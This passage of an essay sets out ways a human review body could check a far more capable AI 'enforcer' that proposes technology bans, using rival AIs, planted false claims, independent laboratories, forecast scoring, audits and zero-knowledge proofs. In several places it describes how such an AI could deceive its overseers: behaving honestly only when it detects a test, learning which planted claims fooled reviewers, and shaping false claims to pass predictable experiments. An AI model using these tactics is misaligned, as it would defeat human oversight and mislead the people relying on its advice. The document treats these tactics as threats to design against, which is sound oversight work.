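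One model disputed 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances. When asked to verify each statement, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds, so it could usually spot false assurances but often didn't check for them. Asking it to judge the code before seeing the notes helped little. Verifying each statement in a separate step raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. A second model gained only half as much, and that gain could have been due to chance.

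These results are mildly encouraging about whether a rival AI would check a danger claim, since such a claim is an alarm. They are more worrying about whether it would check the accompanying assurances, such as a statement that a ban would not interrupt vaccine production. The enforcer also gives a kind of assurance when it says nothing about a technology. A listing body should have its rival adviser verify these assurances separately.

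When advisers disagree, people tend to prefer the one that agrees with them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams failed to take correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time when one AI confirmed their wrong answer.

### Planting false claims

A listing body can't learn from any of these measures how many false claims it accepts. It could find out by planting some false claims itself. Airports already test screeners this way, with a system called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then shows a message that the threat was fictitious.

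An independent office could similarly write false danger claims and submit them in the enforcer's usual format. It would reveal that they were false after the vote but before any ban took effect. To measure how well voters tell true claims from false ones, it would also need to plant true claims, perhaps based on little-known historical dangers.

Planting errors in an AI's output can expose weaknesses in human review that approval rates don't show. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which an AI's wrong suggestions misled radiologists. Counting how often they agreed with the AI would not have shown how badly they were misled.

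Regularly planting false claims may also keep reviewers alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If the AI rarely makes false claims, reviewers could similarly stop expecting them.

The main practical difficulty is planting enough false claims to measure how well members detect them. If members catch 40 of 50 planted claims, their true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent, but if they catch four of five, it could be from about 38 to 96 per cent. A body that rules on a dozen claims a year would need years to plant enough, or would have to hold separate practice sessions, which members might take less seriously.

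A good score could also mislead. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the country had used projected images for years. The images tested whether screeners could recognize a threat on a monitor, while the undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint.

For a listing body, planted false claims would become a weaker test as the enforcer became more capable. People can plant only the lies they can think of, and although another AI might write better ones, they probably wouldn't be as good as the enforcer's own. If the enforcer learned which planted claims had fooled the panel, it would also know what kind of false claim to submit. Planted claims can therefore prove that a panel approves whatever it is given, but not that it would catch a much cleverer liar.

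### Laboratories, data and staff of its own

The US Congress once had a technical staff, the Office of Technology Assessment, to check what government experts told it. Congress created the office in 1972, and it answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. It produced about 750 reports on subjects from lie detectors to missile defence.

Its best-known clash with better-informed officials concerned President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified information, concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn. The office asked outside experts to review it, and they supported Carter.

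In 1995, a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost around $20 million a year. Supporters of the cut said that Congress could get advice elsewhere and that the reports took too long. The office's history shows that a small staff can challenge officials with far more resources, but also that politicians can easily close such an office. A listing body would be safer if its budget were fixed for many years.

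The 1976 Team B exercise is more of a warning. CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside critics use the agency's secret files to write competing estimates of Soviet military power. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims. Most of its members already believed the CIA was too complacent, and the panel concluded that the agency had badly underestimated the threat.

Much of the panel's reasoning held up poorly. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. It found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this might mean the Soviets had already deployed one. A panel that treats missing evidence as a sign of danger would reach the same conclusion whether or not the danger existed.

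Team B was independent of the CIA, but it relied on the CIA's evidence, and its organizers had chosen members whose views were already known. Carter could base his paper on physics that scientists outside the Pentagon understood. A listing body would gain more from laboratories that can produce new results than from critics who reinterpret the enforcer's evidence.

Even good laboratories can test only what someone thinks to test. As the enforcer's lead in knowledge grows, the staff will rely on it more to tell them which experiment would settle a question. They could still run the experiment without its help, and an experiment that reliably works is hard to fake.

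### Scoring forecasts first

The enforcer could also earn trust by making predictions that people can check. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and over many forecasts, forecasters score best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70 per cent and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90 per cent.

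A good record takes time to build. If the enforcer makes 300 confident predictions and all come true, the body can be about 95 per cent sure that its error rate on such questions is below 1 per cent. After only 20 correct predictions, the body could be equally sure only that the rate is below about 14 per cent.

A good record on easy questions also doesn't justify trust on hard ones. The body should ask for forecasts that rest on the same reasoning as the danger claim, such as how accurately a new method will copy a harmless stretch of DNA. If the enforcer's model of the chemistry is wrong, some of these forecasts should turn out wrong too.

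The method works much less well against deliberate deception. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use. An enforcer with this ability could keep a clean record by being honest only when tested.

Random audits would help if the enforcer could not predict them. If inspectors check a random 10 per cent of its statements, an enforcer that makes 20 false ones has only a 12 per cent chance of going undetected. But the enforcer can be certain that nobody will release a pandemic virus to test a forecast of how many people it would kill, so audits could not test its most important statements.

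### What happens when the body is unsure

Members will often remain undecided after using all these methods, so the charter has to say what happens then. The right default depends on the cost of each mistake. If *W* is the cost of a wrong ban and *D* is the cost of a missed danger, a ban is worthwhile when the chance of danger is greater than

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

Suppose a new method of DNA synthesis would speed up vaccine production. Banning it if it is safe would lead to 100,000 deaths over 20 years, and allowing it if it is dangerous would lead to a million. The threshold for a ban is then about a 9 per cent chance of danger. If members think the chance is 5 per cent, a ban would lead to 95,000 deaths on average and allowing the method would lead to 50,000, so it should stay legal. If allowing a dangerous method would kill 100 million people, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent and the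 method should be banned.

A single default for every technology would therefore be a mistake. The body could set a default for each class of technology, such as pathogens or nuclear materials, before any claim arrives. If it waited until then, the enforcer could influence the default by supplying the estimates of *W* and *D* along with its claim.

A provisional ban is a possible compromise while inventors still control the method. In the first version of the example, a 90-day ban causes about 1,200 deaths if the method is safe. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the method is dangerous, and laboratories have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a real danger in that time, the ban saves 25,000 lives on average, which easily justifies the delay.

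The delay is useful only if someone is running tests. Otherwise the ban just postpones the decision, yet each further 90 days will seem minor compared with a million deaths. Members could renew a ban for 20 years on this reasoning without ever deciding that it was justified. To prevent this, the charter could let every provisional ban lapse unless members vote to renew it and name a test whose results are due before the next deadline.

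Expiry dates have a mixed record. The fentanyl order became permanent after repeated extensions. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government demand business records in security investigations, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it several times, but the 2015 deadline helped force an end to the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress let the section lapse in 2020.

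Requiring a supermajority changes which mistakes a voting body makes, but it doesn't make the members better judges. Suppose 15 members vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time.

| Votes needed to list | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 79% | 21% | 0.57 |
| 10 of 15 | 40% | 3% | 0.37 |

The two-thirds rule prevents most wrong bans but also blocks 60 per cent of justified ones. It offers no protection if members defer to the AI. If each member approves 90 per cent of claims, whether true or false, more than 99 per cent of both kinds will get the ten votes needed. A supermajority makes most sense for permanent bans on technologies with large benefits, and a simple majority for short emergency bans.

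### Evidence too dangerous to publish

When publishing the evidence would help attackers, a small panel with security clearance can examine it in private. In 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity reviewed two unpublished papers about making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, and recommended removing key details. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions and hearing more from the researchers, members voted unanimously to support full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of the other.

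The board did not simply approve what it received, and its members could disagree, but they were scientists reading other scientists' work. Secrecy would hamper a panel reviewing an enforcer more, because its members could not consult the few outsiders who might recognize a flaw. The surveillance court's outside advocates were similarly limited because they could challenge only what the government showed them.

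A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead due for dismantling is real, but the country that owns it wants to keep the design secret.

The owner first loads sets of detectors with a negative image of the pattern that neutrons should make after passing through a genuine warhead. The inspector then randomly chooses which set to place behind a trusted reference warhead and which behind the one under test. If the two warheads match, each pattern cancels its negative and the detectors show a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design. If the owner has prepared a special set to hide a fake, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of putting it behind the genuine warhead and exposing the trick. After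 ten independent rounds, the owner's chance of escaping detection is about one in 1,000.

Physicists demonstrated a physical zero-knowledge proof in 2016 using arrangements of metal cubes. Computer scientists have also used zero-knowledge proofs to show that they know how to exploit flaws in real software, including the Heartbleed bug, without revealing the attack.

These methods would still work if the enforcer were far more capable than the people checking it, because the checkers don't have to understand the secret. But they work only when people can state exactly what the proof must show. Inspectors verifying a warhead need another one they already know is genuine to compare it with, and there is no such reference for a virus that has never existed. The enforcer could prove that a secret genetic sequence scores above some level in an agreed computer model of disease spread, but people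 would still have to decide whether the model was right, as they would with a formal proof.

### One claim through a combined procedure

Suppose the enforcer claims that the DNA synthesis method from the earlier example would let a small laboratory make a pandemic virus. The stakes are the same as in that example, so the threshold for a lasting ban is about 9 per cent. The numbers below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

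Members first read a plain description of the method, without the enforcer's verdict, and record sealed estimates of the danger, typically 5 per cent. They then see the enforcer's claim and impose a 90-day ban while they investigate. From its audits and forecasting record, the staff estimate a 5 per cent chance that the enforcer would claim danger regardless of the truth, and that it is otherwise right 99 per cent of the time. Its claim therefore multiplies the odds of danger by about 17.

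A rival AI with access to the same data finds no flaw in the claim. It would find no flaw in 90 per cent of true claims, but it shares many of the enforcer's errors, so it would also find none in 70 per cent of false ones. Finally, independent laboratories use the method to build a harmless sequence of similar length and difficulty. They would succeed for 95 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones.

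| Stage | Chance of danger afterwards | What the body still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed estimates | 5% | That the enforcer has not left out a more dangerous technology |
| Enforcer's claim | 47% | That it is as honest on uncheckable claims as on checkable ones |
| Rival AI finds no flaw | 53% | That the enforcer's surveillance data are complete and unaltered |
| Laboratories succeed | 84% | That the real virus would spread as the enforcer predicts |
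| Laboratories fail instead | 7% | That the enforcer did not mislead them about how to run the test |

If the laboratories succeed, members vote for a lasting ban. If the laboratories fail, the ban expires on day 90, and the body must trust the enforcer to stop enforcing it.

Without the laboratory result, the body would approve every claim like this one, because the chance of danger would stay above 9 per cent even if the rival AI had found a flaw. Its discrimination would therefore be zero. Using the laboratories raises that to 0.75, because the body then rejects 80 per cent of false claims and 5 per cent of true ones.

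That figure assumes the enforcer cannot predict the test. If it knew which experiment the laboratories would run, it could submit only false claims that would pass, such as one about a method that builds long DNA sequences but could never produce a working virus. The body would then approve every false claim it received. To make this harder, the staff should choose the experiment after the enforcer submits its claim, and sometimes choose one the enforcer did not suggest.
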